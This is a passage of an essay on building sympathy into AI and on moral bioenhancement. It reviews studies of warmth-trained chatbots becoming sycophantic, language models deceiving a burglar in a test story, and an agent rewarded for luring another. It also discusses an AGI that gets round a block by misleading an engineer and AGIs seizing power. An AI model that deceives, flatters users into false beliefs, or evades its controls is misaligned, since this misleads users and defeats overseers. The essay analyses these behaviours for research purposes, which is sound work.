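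An AGI could not observe people's rewards directly and would have to infer their feelings. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes an AI that maximises the rewards of everyone it knows, and assumes that the AI can estimate those rewards because people's reward functions resemble its own. If the assumption is wrong, the AI will give people what it would like in their place. *Social drives 1* describes the same mistake in humans, who sometimes want their friends to be in situations that they themselves would enjoy. If an AGI made this mistake, a larger w would make it try harder to give people the wrong thing.

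### A prisoner's dilemma with adjustable empathy

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, varied the coefficient itself. Two programs play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each program usually picks the action with the higher value of

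(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

where λ is its empathy. A λ of 0.5 is equivalent to a w of 1.

| λ of both programs | Rounds in which both cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% |

The rise is steep, so a programmer who increased λ from 0.1 to 0.2 and saw little change could easily conclude that empathy does not matter.

Some of the programs also learned to predict their partner's behaviour. When two of these had a λ of 0, they never both cooperated, and they did no better than selfish programs that couldn't predict. When two had a λ of 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The team varied prediction and motivation separately, and only motivation produced cooperation.

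Empathy became a disadvantage when only one player had it. A program with an empathy setting (λ) of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected almost every time, and it ended up about 5 points behind per round.

This follows from the payoffs. If the partner is going to defect, the empathic program loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4. Cooperating is worthwhile when 4λ is greater than 1 − λ, which means λ must exceed 0.2. If the partner is going to cooperate, the program loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so λ must exceed 0.4. The program therefore needs less empathy to cooperate with a partner who defects than with one who cooperates.

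The program can cooperate even when it correctly predicts that its partner will defect, because it values the partner's winnings. The partner therefore does not have to deceive it. Albarracin and colleagues note that better prediction does not let the program withdraw its cooperation while λ stays fixed.

Planning ahead increased cooperation in one case, when a program with a λ of 0.3 played against a partner that copied the program's previous move. The program cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round and 95% of the time when it planned two rounds ahead, because it could then predict that cooperating now would bring cooperation later. The increase reflected mostly prudence rather than kindness, and it appeared only because the partner retaliated. Between two equally empathic programs, planning ahead made no difference or slightly reduced cooperation.

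Albarracin's team also gave some programs a negative weight on the partner's payoff, which amounts to spite. Two spiteful programs defected in 100% of rounds and two selfish ones in 99.9%. Someone who tested an AGI only in games like this could not tell whether it was hostile or merely indifferent.

Any system that trades its own reward against someone else's should be exploitable in the same way, including an AGI with Sympathy Reward. But the programmers set λ by hand and gave both players the same power, and neither player could ignore the other. An AGI's owners might want it to let them take advantage of it, but it would be more worrying if it let a thief or a hostile AI do so.

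### Sharing another's hunger

Other researchers have tried to build agents that share each other's feelings. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents learned to keep an internal state, similar to hunger, within a healthy range, and could give each other food. Agents that could only perceive a partner's need did not reliably share food. They did share when the experimenters linked the two agents' internal states, so that one agent's need affected the other. Agents that could both perceive the need and be affected by it shared more selectively.

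As in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, knowing about a need was not enough. But an agent that feeds its partner because the partner's hunger has become its own problem is acting on something like personal distress. Cutting the link between them would serve it just as well as handing over the food. Batson's students faced a harder test because they could walk away from Elaine.

Related work imitates the brain more closely. In 2022, Hui Feng, Yi Zeng and Enmeng Lu published a model of empathy and applied it to an altruistic rescue task. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) describes the model as simulating pain and using artificial neurons that communicate in pulses to imitate mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*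 (2025) draws on this model and on a later one for building moral agents. Wyrick considers such attempts still rudimentary. A rescue by such an agent would show that simulated pain can drive helpful behaviour in a task designed for it, but an AGI would have to notice by itself that somebody needed rescuing.

Wyrick's own experiment used small networks and a cooperative game called Frog and Toad. Some networks developed shared patterns for their own distress and the other character's, along with one unit that seemed to influence helping. This happened only in networks of suitable size, perhaps because a large network can memorise each situation separately. The result is evidence that a network can represent its own trouble and another's in similar ways, which Byrnes's theory also requires. But the networks learned from labelled examples and had no reward function, so the result doesn't show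 that they wanted to help.

### Training chatbots to sound warm

Chatbot companies mostly work on how empathic their chatbots sound. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured what else changes when models are trained to sound warmer. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies: Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o itself and two sizes of Llama.

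In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the warm versions made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, a relative increase of about 60%, since the originals were wrong only 4 to 35% of the time. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests and presumably describes the worst conditions. In one example, most models call the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack a hoax, while a warm model might reply that coughing is an interesting response to one.

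The team ruled out several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after the researchers allowed for length. The strongest evidence came from training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a similar effect, but a smaller and less consistent one.

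Agar worried about strengthening one moral trait while the others stayed the same, but here the researchers raised one trait and a different one got worse. They suggest that warm people often avoid contradicting anyone in the human writing from which models learn, so a model that learns to be warm also learns to be evasive. They cite similar surprises from other experiments, in which training a model on insecure code or bad advice led it to recommend illegal acts. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could raise w without changing any other number in the reward function, but an AGI that learned its manners from people might still come to associate kindness with agreement.

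The researchers also suggest that people who rate chatbot replies prefer warmth to accuracy, and that models learn this preference from the ratings. That resembles the AGI that tells Hugh what he wants to hear. So the study may be more relevant to Approval Reward than to Sympathy Reward, even though the researchers changed neither.

An earlier version was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers were right to drop "empathetic", because they measured how friendly the text sounded. Neither version shows that the models predicted feelings any better or cared more about anyone. All five models date from 2024, and companies may now use training methods that preserve accuracy better.

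Asking a model about its empathy doesn't help much either. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o scored 14 on an empathy questionnaire and several other models scored 0, while three groups of people averaged between 41 and 45. A chatbot that has learned to deny having feelings will presumably score low however it treats people, while a con man could score high.

### Making a model treat others as itself

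In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) started from the finding that unusually altruistic people's brains respond more similarly to their own distress and other people's than most people's brains do. They wanted language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, and expected this to make the models less deceptive.

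They trained the models on pairs of sentences. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has the same goal and the model must suggest a room to him. The training made the model's internal activity on the two sentences more similar, without specifying an answer. The team then tested the models on a story in which the model and Bob, a burglar, both have the goal of stealing an expensive object, but only the model is told where it is. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap object counted as deception.

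| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The side effects were small. On a general test of ability, Mistral's score stayed the same and the other two models' scores fell by less than half a point, from just under 9. The models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own every time, except for CalmeRys, which did so 95% of the time. When the story changed to a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases.

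The explanation is less well supported than the numbers. In Gemma, the overlap did not increase in the layers the researchers had measured in the other two models. They found an increase only after they looked at a different set of layers.

A critic argued online that the result was unsurprising, because the true answer is obvious when a model advises itself, and a model that treats both questions alike will give the true answer to both. Vaiana replied that the training pulls both representations towards each other, so the model could just as well have started lying to itself or answering at random. Vaiana also objected that the training sentences contained no information about what was in any room. Both points are fair. But Vaiana conceded that the team had not compared the method with ordinary training on honest answers, and had not shown that it generalises robustly to other behaviour.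 Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the overlap achieved anything that training on a few hundred honest answers would not.

It is also doubtful that the models became kinder. The "honest" answer tells a burglar where to find the valuables.

Carauleanu's team ran a second experiment, using reinforcement-learning agents, which are closer to the AGI Byrnes describes. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know followed the blue one. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, then added the overlap training while continuing to reward deception. The blue agent came to behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. This suggests that training an agent's representations directly can outweigh the effect of its reward, at least while that training continues.

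The researchers measured "overlap" by comparing the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was out of sight with its activity when the red agent appeared nearby. An agent that completely ignored the red one would therefore get a perfect score. Such an agent would never lure anyone into a trap or help anyone out of one. The training may have made the blue agent honest by teaching it to ignore the red agent.

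*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method for relying mainly on intuition and for requiring researchers to correctly locate a model's representations of itself and others. It proposes instead that an AI should detect other agents and use its own decision process to work out how they choose. This could improve the AI's predictions, but it would still need a reason to treat other agents well, even if it understood them perfectly.

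Researchers can also change a trait directly by altering a model's internal activity. For example, they compare the activity when the model flatters someone and when it doesn't, then add or subtract the difference while the model is writing. This is called representation engineering, and Carauleanu and colleagues place their own method in the same family. Any generosity that a brain-like AGI gained this way would fade, as an edited desire would, unless something rewarded it.

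### Steering by displayed emotion

Byrnes warns that feelings, real or faked, can be used to manipulate anyone who sympathises. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues partly tests this. They added a sentence to some of their questions expressing the user's emotion. When the user said they were sad, the gap in errors between the warm models and the originals grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2.

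When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was also 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 12.1 points when users expressed an emotion as well. In the paper's example, a user says he feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model comforts him and agrees.

The researchers wrote the sad sentences in the experiment themselves, so even faked sadness was enough to make the models less accurate. The training had given the models no detectable sympathy, which suggests that a machine that only sounds sympathetic can be steered by emotion too. The researchers suggest training models on replies that are both warm and honest, such as those of skilled therapists. This might correct a bad habit of speech, but an AGI that really wanted people to feel better would still have a motive to tell them comforting lies.

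Stronger sympathy makes such an AGI easier to fool even if it judges the evidence perfectly. Suppose that helping someone costs the AGI 4 units of reward and would relieve 10 units of distress if the distress is real. It should help when

w × (probability that the distress is real) × 10 > 4

With a w of 1, the AGI helps only if it thinks a plea is more than 40% likely to be genuine, and raising w to 4 lowers that threshold to 10%. If one plea in five is genuine and the AGI can't tell which, it ignores them all when w is 1. When w is 4, it answers them all, and four out of five people it helps are pretending. That may be the right policy if helping takes few resources and the suffering is terrible, but people will learn that pretending works.

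Better lie detection would help against pretenders, but it would not protect an AGI in the position of Albarracin's empathic program, which correctly predicted that its partner would cheat and kept paying him because it gave weight to his winnings. To protect such an AGI, programmers would need to make its concern depend on how the other party behaves, or give it another motive, such as a sense of fairness, that could outweigh its sympathy. The first option would bring back something like the friend-or-enemy setting, which they had good reasons to fix.

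Lie detection also fails when the feelings are real. *Social drives 1* adds that when someone cares about a person's feelings, that person has an incentive to actually have the feelings that get results. An AGI that gave most of its attention to the most miserable patient on a ward would reward misery, and patients might learn to be miserable without deciding to pretend. Byrnes notes that the same problem applies to Approval Reward. People who wanted something from an AGI that craved their approval might get it just by looking disappointed, without being unhappy.

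## Whether stronger empathy takes away the freedom to do wrong

Albarracin's empathic program could not change its empathy setting in response to anything it learned about its partner. John Harris fears that moral bioenhancement would leave people in a similar position, doing good because they could do nothing else.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, takes his objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made people unable to do wrong and still left them free. He thinks evolution has already given us enough of a sense of justice to resist doing wrong. But he argues that people must be able to choose whether to do what they know is good, since "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He values this freedom so highly that he hopes he would not trade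 it for survival.

He does not object to moral improvement itself. He approves of teaching children to imagine being treated the way they treat others, and he welcomes drugs that help people think better in general. He distrusts drugs that act directly on moral feelings, because he thinks they bypass reasoning.

Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that the "freedom to fall" is ambiguous, and Harris's objection combines several claims. A drug might remove an option, so that a man could not steal even if he decided to. It might make him insensitive to reasons, so that he gave money to anyone who looked sad, whether or not they needed it. Or it might take away the credit for his honesty, because the drug caused it. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a prisoner loses most of his options but can still reason, and a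 man who decides not to rob a till deserves credit even if, unknown to him, it was locked.

### Kind people and their options

Some people are naturally much kinder than others, and Persson and Savulescu deny that this makes them less free. They think women are on average more altruistic and less aggressive than men, partly for biological reasons, yet nobody supposes that women have less free will. So a treatment that gave callous men the sympathy of kind men should leave them as free as kind men are now. Harris accepts the point about women, and in *How to be Good* he even proposes a "radical feminization of men". Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that this is moral bioenhancement.

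A kind woman may find it unthinkable to torture a child, but she is not like a kleptomaniac, who cannot resist the urge to steal. Persson and Savulescu want to make weak moral motives as strong as those of the best people, not irresistible. Existing treatments do much less than that. Crockett's volunteers on citalopram were still willing to give a stranger electric shocks for money, though they wanted more for each shock. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* similarly argues that electric and magnetic stimulation would probably shift people's tendencies in some decisions and leave them free to choose.

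Persson and Savulescu also argue more generally that drugs for moral enhancement would leave us free. If we are free even though causes fully determine what we do, then a drug merely changes those causes. If we are free only because causes do not fully determine our choices, then no drug can fully determine them either. This argument proves too much, because it would also show that a drug that made people obey every order took away none of their freedom. A drug that increased sympathy would differ from the obedience drug in how it affected a person's own judgement. A man who thinks he ought to help the poor but spends the money on himself would, with more sympathy, do more of what he already thinks right.

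Douglas makes a similar distinction in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. He concedes that a drug that gave him a powerful desire to donate to charity might restrict his freedom by imposing a brute urge on his true self. A drug that removed a bias would instead increase his freedom. His example is a judge called James, who grew up among racists and knows that the feelings he acquired there still make him harsher towards black defendants. If James weakens those feelings, he is freer to judge as he believes he should. By this standard, amplifying empathy is a less clear case than weakening racial aversion because it adds an urge. It may free someone who already wants to care more but constrain someone who doesn't.

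### Feelings that depend on reasons

Harris thinks that an aversion to a racial group, unlike a fear of spiders, probably rests on false beliefs, for which the obvious remedy is education. Douglas answers that psychologists have found a kind of racial bias that doesn't correlate with stereotyped beliefs. Even when a false belief causes a feeling, we can sometimes change the feeling without correcting the belief. Painkillers relieve pain without healing the injury, and therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by gradual exposure, even if the patient still believes the spiders are poisonous.

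People also do this to themselves without drugs. Douglas imagines a habitual philanderer who stays away from the places where he is tempted. Another man, who can't summon much sympathy for the global poor, sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice. Neither method works by correcting a mistaken belief, and Douglas doubts that either man does anything wrong.

A direct influence on feelings is not always objectionable. It matters more whether the stronger feeling still depends on the facts. Persson and Savulescu say that sympathy is always *for* something, such as someone's suffering, and that by enhancing it they mean making people feel more of it when they have reason to. A drug that clouded people's awareness of suffering could not enhance their sympathy. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, suggests a test. Someone who helps for the right reasons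 would not have been moved to help in the same way if the other person had not been in need. Beer fails this test because a few beers can make a man feel love for everyone in the pub, including a pickpocket.

Persson and Savulescu's reply is therefore true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether any drug meets that definition. The anonymous trust game can't show whether oxytocin does, because investors learn nothing about whether their partner deserves to be trusted.

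Harris also worries, drawing on an essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson, that a drug that dulled hostility might dull strong aversions that seem to be part of morality, such as what we feel towards someone who has tortured a person we love. He says he would welcome a treatment precise enough to avoid this, but he doubts that we will ever have one, and oxytocin and citalopram are little reason for him to think otherwise.

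### The God Machine

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson imagined a supercomputer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's thoughts. When it detects that someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It allows lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion. People who would never decide to kill anyone live exactly as they did before.

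Savulescu and Persson don't count this as moral enhancement, because the machine doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do what is right. The would-be murderer is as callous as ever but can no longer kill. More sympathy would make him less inclined to kill but still able to. They defend the machine anyway. They accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself but think murder and torture are worse.

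The machine is based on an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to make the right decision if you were about to make the wrong one. You make the right decision on your own, so the mechanism never does anything. You could not have decided wrongly, but you acted for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, and you seem to deserve the same praise. This is a good answer to the claim that there is no virtue in doing what you must.

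In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies with examples of people who lose an ability without knowing it. A government secretly cancels a man's passport. The God Machine wipes out Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. A seriously ill woman keeps enough painkillers to end her life if she needs to, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills. Harris argues that all three have lost something, even if they never try to use it.

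Harris is right that losing an alternative can be a harm, but this doesn't refute Frankfurt, because a person can still deserve credit for a choice after losing the alternative. The size of the harm depends on what the alternative was worth. Harris's examples are all things a decent person might want to do, and it is much harder to say what anyone loses by becoming unable to torture a child.

*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises the problem that we seemingly could not praise people living under the God Machine for refraining from terrible acts. Frankfurt's case suggests that they would still deserve praise whenever the machine did not intervene. But because its interventions go unnoticed, people could not tell whether they or their neighbours had restrained themselves.

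Sparrow raises a different objection, drawn from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. The God Machine could use the techniques that prevent wrongdoing to control any of our motives, so it dominates even the people whose minds it never changes. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, and that the machine should stop the assembly from ever permitting the torture of innocent people. A fixed list of rules partly answers Sparrow, since a machine that cannot exceed its instructions has less power, but it also lets the people who wrote the list bind everyone who comes after them.

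Harris doubts that such a machine would keep to its instructions. It would have to think for itself to do its job, and it might decide that what people see leads them into temptation, and so make all future children blind.

### Voluntary, compulsory and secret treatment

Sparrow's worry about power mostly disappears when people choose enhancement for themselves. At worst, he says, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and within limits we accept this. Ulysses, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The philosopher Vojin Rakić agrees with Persson and Savulescu that moral bioenhancement is important, but insists that it be voluntary.

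A voluntary programme might attract too few people. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (Sparrow, 2014) applies this concern to climate change. If few others take the drug, my taking it achieves nothing, and if most of them do, I can enjoy the benefits without it. A voluntary programme therefore depends on the public spirit it is supposed to create. This argument is somewhat overstated, because many people already make sacrifices for the public good, and a weak-willed person might want help to live up to his principles. The argument is more convincing for terrorists, who are unlikely to volunteer.

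Persson and Savulescu think that some children should receive moral bioenhancement if it becomes available. They see no reason why a biomedical treatment would restrict freedom more than the moral education we already give children without their consent. They add that the children are unlikely to regret the treatment later. That proves little, since a child made obedient by a drug might not regret it either.

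The comparison with education is stronger, but Sparrow rejects it. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argues that a teacher addresses a pupil as someone who could answer back and must be able to justify the lesson to her, while someone who gives her a drug treats her as an object to adjust. Yet much of early education consists of rewards and punishments, and Douglas notes that even Kant accepted these as a preparation for moral reasoning. Parents could also owe a child a justification for giving her a drug. The remaining difference is that she can reconsider her parents' teaching when she grows up, but she can't reverse a genetic change by reasoning about it. A pill that she can stop taking is more like education in this respect.

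Many people seem to care how empathy is increased. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* (Budić, Galjak and Rakić, 2021) describes an American experiment in which 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully and a programme that increased empathy. Participants were less willing to make the programme compulsory if it used a pill than if it used a video game. In the paper's own survey of 337 people in Serbia, those who distrusted biomedical means also tended to worry about free will, identity and tradition. Sparrow's distinction explains only part of this, because a video game can also change a child's feelings without giving him any reasons.

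The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield goes further than Persson and Savulescu. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), he argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, the government should administer it without telling anyone. He regards moral bioenhancement as a public health measure and thinks secrecy would better serve the values of public health, including liberty and equality. Secrecy would at least spare the government from forcing a drug on people who refused.

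Alexander Zambrano objected that secret treatment fails the conditions under which a health measure may restrict liberty, and that it undermines autonomy more than open treatment does. Crutchfield rejects both objections in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). But people who don't know they are taking a drug cannot report its side effects or vote against it. Crutchfield's argument is also conditional, holding that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should be secret. Anyone who finds secret treatment intolerable can conclude instead that it should not be compulsory. Secrecy isn't always wrong, since the man with the television also changes his feelings by means he can't perceive, but he set up the television himself and can turn it off.

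### Better people and equal votes

Sparrow expects that even a universal programme, such as adding drugs to the drinking water, would work better on some people than on others. If a test could then identify some citizens as consistently more moral because of their biology, he thinks they would have at least an initial claim to more say in political decisions. Even if the treatments didn't work, a bogus science of moral enhancement could give an authoritarian group an excuse to rule.

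He also argues that the government would have to decide what good character is, and that a programme that made people more altruistic might make it harder for them to live as their own culture or religion recommends. He concedes that this objection applies equally to an ambitious programme of moral education, and that nearly everyone agrees that murder, rape and torture are wrong.

The best reply on political power is that votes aren't a reward for virtue. People already differ greatly in kindness, and democracies don't give kinder people extra votes. A kind person may know nothing about interest rates, and people need votes partly to protect themselves from well-meaning others.

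Agar fears that sufficiently enhanced people would come to treat ordinary people much as we treat laboratory animals. Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, replies that morally superior beings should resemble the best people we know, such as Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector who helped Jews survive in the sewers of Lvov during the Nazi occupation. This is reassuring about the intentions of enhanced people, but it does not answer Sparrow's objection, because a ruling class of people like Socha would have the same power over everyone else as Pettit's kindly master has over his slave.

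### Changing an AGI's drives without its consent

Programmers who choose a brain-like AGI's drives before they first run it don't override anyone's wishes, because the AGI doesn't yet exist. It could not have chosen its own drives, just as children don't choose their genes. Persson and Savulescu's comparison with naturally kind people therefore fits a new AGI even better than it fits a patient. The programmers could still wrong the AGI in other ways, for example by building a mind bound to suffer.

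If programmers raise the strength of a running AGI's sympathy, w, its existing desires will change gradually as it learns, whereas editing its learned desires directly will change them immediately. Crutchfield has argued that moral enhancement can disrupt someone's psychology so much that it changes their personal identity, in which case it might in effect kill them. On that view, a gradual change would be safer for the AGI than a sudden one, because more of its earlier self would survive each step.

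The programmers could ask the AGI for its consent, but they might not learn much from the answer. An AGI with little sympathy might refuse more, since it would expect to give up things it wants for the sake of people it doesn't care about. It would probably approve after the change, but so would an AGI that the programmers had made docile, so its approval is poor evidence that they treated it well. Even consent given beforehand may be unreliable, because an AGI with strong Approval Reward has a motive to agree to whatever the people it admires suggest.

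The programmers need the AGI's consent only if it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. If it isn't, changing its drives doesn't wrong it, it loses nothing of value if it can no longer do wrong, and nobody owes it credit for acting well. But the programmers still need to know why it acts well, because an AGI that behaves only because something prevents it from misbehaving may be dangerous once it finds a way around that restraint.

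The programmers also need the AGI's sympathy to respond to reasons. If it helped people whether or not they needed help, it could easily harm them. The programmers could apply Sparrow's test more strictly than any doctor could. They could run two copies of the AGI with the same patient, in pain in one case and comfortable in the other, and compare what the copies did.

If the AGI is a moral patient, its owners' power over it becomes a matter of justice. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) argues that machines with a human-like moral psychology would plausibly be conscious, have wills of their own and deserve rights and freedoms similar to ours. We would then have to ensure that humans and machines had a morally appropriate amount of control over each other, which he thinks would be extremely difficult because the machines' abilities would probably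 differ so greatly from ours. An AGI whose owners could rewrite its drives at any moment would be in the position of Pettit's slave, even if they never did.

Similar rights might not include a right to refuse every change. Societies restrain dangerous people to protect others, and an AGI that could disempower humanity would be far more dangerous than any prisoner. Its owners might be justified in strengthening its sympathy against its will, though they would have reason to make the smallest sufficient change and explain it to the AGI. They would also have a strong reason to choose its drives carefully before first running it, when doing so would not override anyone's will.

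### A drive and a block

More sympathy gives an AGI a stronger reason not to harm people, whereas a block prevents it from taking certain actions whatever its reasons. Suppose an AGI runs a power grid, and cutting off a town's electricity would cause 5 units of distress. If the AGI gives distress a weight w of 2, the distress counts as −10 in its decision, and if w is 4, it counts as −20. A second AGI has a block and can never cut off a town.

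| What the AGI gains by cutting the power | Sympathy, w = 2 | Sympathy, w = 4 | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saving worth 3 to the AGI | Leaves the power on | Leaves it on | Leaves it on |
| A finished project worth 15 to the AGI | Cuts it off | Leaves it on | Leaves it on |
| Preventing a fire that would cause 20 units of distress | Cuts it off | Cuts it off | Leaves it on |

Doubling w makes the AGI give up its project but leaves it able to cut the power when a fire threatens the town. It can still do wrong, because with a w of 4 it would cut off the town to finish a project worth 25. The block prevents this however much the project is worth, but it also stops the AGI from cutting the power during a fire, so the town burns.

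Developers might therefore want an AGI that can break a rule when it has a good enough reason. Rules can also be wicked, and an AGI that could not disobey the authorities could not have done what Socha did. But an AGI that breaks rules whenever it thinks it should might be mistaken, and its mistakes could affect everyone. Persson and Savulescu's division between grave and petty wrongs suggests a compromise. Developers could block a few actions that are almost never justified and would be catastrophic, such as releasing a lethal virus, and let the AGI's drives decide the rest. Harris thinks that people need the freedom to fall if they are to be good, but letting an AGI earn moral credit does not seem to justify risking a deadly epidemic.

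A block can't replace good motives, however. It only works if it recognises the forbidden action, and an AGI that still wants to finish its project may find another way to get the power cut. It could tell an engineer that the line to the town is faulty and let him switch it off. The block is least dependable in the most capable AGIs, which most need it, because they will find more of these ways around it.

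A sufficiently powerful AGI with strong sympathy might also decide to become a God Machine, since preventing every murder would spare people much suffering. Approval Reward might restrain it if it expected people to object, but the God Machine works without anyone noticing.

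## Who should choose the setting

Somebody has to choose how strong an AGI's sympathy is before the AGI can decide anything, including whether to become a God Machine. Moral bioenhancement raises the same difficulty, which Persson and Savulescu call the bootstrapping problem. The people who would pay for the research, approve the drugs and decide who takes them are the unenhanced people whose motives supposedly aren't good enough.

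### Unenhanced people in charge

Persson and Savulescu say that people must care enough about becoming better to fund the research, and must then use the results wisely. They aren't worried about funding, because they see no reason why the research should be expensive. They are much less confident about wise use, since humans have used so many other technologies unwisely. But they warn that too much pessimism could lead people to abandon a good idea too early. They also expect drugs and politics to reinforce each other, since more altruistic voters would support social reforms that could improve people further.

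This is a reasonable answer as long as some people are good enough to begin. Many people know that they ought to do more for others than they do, and Persson and Savulescu describe most of the enhancement they recommend as overcoming weakness of will. A heavy drinker can, when sober, ask a doctor for a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant. Someone who sees nothing wrong with himself won't ask. Persson and Savulescu admit that pride makes many of us reluctant to acknowledge our moral failings, so money is not the only obstacle to getting started.

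They also accept that a few dangerous people will remain whatever anyone does, so they want the state to watch its citizens far more closely than it does to fight ordinary crime, even if that weakens the right to privacy. But unenhanced officials would run the surveillance too.

### When others do not join in

Glannon (2018), in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, points out that moral enhancement would require many people to cooperate. Large numbers of healthy volunteers would have to risk their health in trials. The drug would have to affect most people's brains in much the same way, and most people would have to take it. The programme would fail if enough of them opted out.

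People who opted out could also take advantage of those who didn't. *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* mentions Masahiro Morioka and John Shook's worry that enhanced people would be easier to dominate because they would be less aggressive. Sparrow adds that they might find it harder to succeed in a competitive economy. Albarracin's empathic program had this problem when it kept cooperating with a selfish partner.

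How easily enhanced people could be exploited depends on which trait is enhanced. More sympathy alone would probably make them easier to exploit, but a stronger sense of justice, which includes the urge to punish cheats, might make them harder to exploit. The objection therefore applies most to drugs like citalopram, which made volunteers accept more unfair offers. A government could make enhancement compulsory for its own citizens, but not for its rivals.

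### What developers would choose

A man who takes an empathy pill bears the consequences himself, and may end up giving away more of his money. An AGI's developers would be choosing how much somebody else cares, and their income would depend on how well that AGI sold. An AGI that craved a customer's approval might tell her that her business plan was brilliant, and it would probably sell better than one that cared about her and might advise her to cancel her subscription.

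A company can build a flatterer without intending to. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding the model accordingly. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that this teaches models to win approval and gives them no coherent ethics. The raters are seldom experts in ethics and often can't tell whether a complicated argument is sound, so they may reward a confident tone or neat formatting. A company that trained a brain-like AGI's Approval Reward on customer satisfaction could make the same mistake.

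Byrnes expects little better from the people now working towards brain-like AGI. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that most of them either dismiss the risk of human extinction or think some inadequate plan will deal with it. He says we will be lucky if they ask for advice rather than choose whatever reward function would make the most impressive publication. This is one man's opinion of his colleagues, but he knows them well because his employer, Astera, is among the groups trying to build such an AGI.

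Byrnes also begs his readers not to found their own, more careful company. He says that several existing developers, including OpenAI, started roughly that way, and that the growing number of projects has made the situation worse. This is a version of the bootstrapping problem in which each founder trusts his own judgement more than everyone else's.

### One caring AGI among several

Even a wise developer can choose the drives of only its own company's AGI. Byrnes says that if the first brain-like AGI safely cured cancer, he would ask about the second, and if the second safely proved a famous theorem, he would ask about the third. Sooner or later, somebody would build an AGI that seized power, or would use an AGI to prevent that.

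As with terrorists, one uncaring AGI might be enough to cause a disaster, however kind the others were. Surveillance might not prevent this. Byrnes assumes that training a brain-like AGI will take far less computing power than most people imagine, so governments would find it extremely hard to track who was doing it.

The company with the caring AGI could ask it how to protect the world from the others. In the comments on his article, Byrnes explains why a company might get a useless answer from an AGI that cared only about its own rewards. If the company judges the plan by how it sounds, the AGI will produce one that sounds good. The company could threaten to punish the AGI if a rival's machine destroyed the world, but if that happened, nobody would be left to carry out the punishment. The AGI would need its own reason to want the plan to work. Concern for people could be that reason, so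 a caring AGI might still be useful against an uncaring one if humans believed its advice.

### Would an AGI raise its own sympathy?

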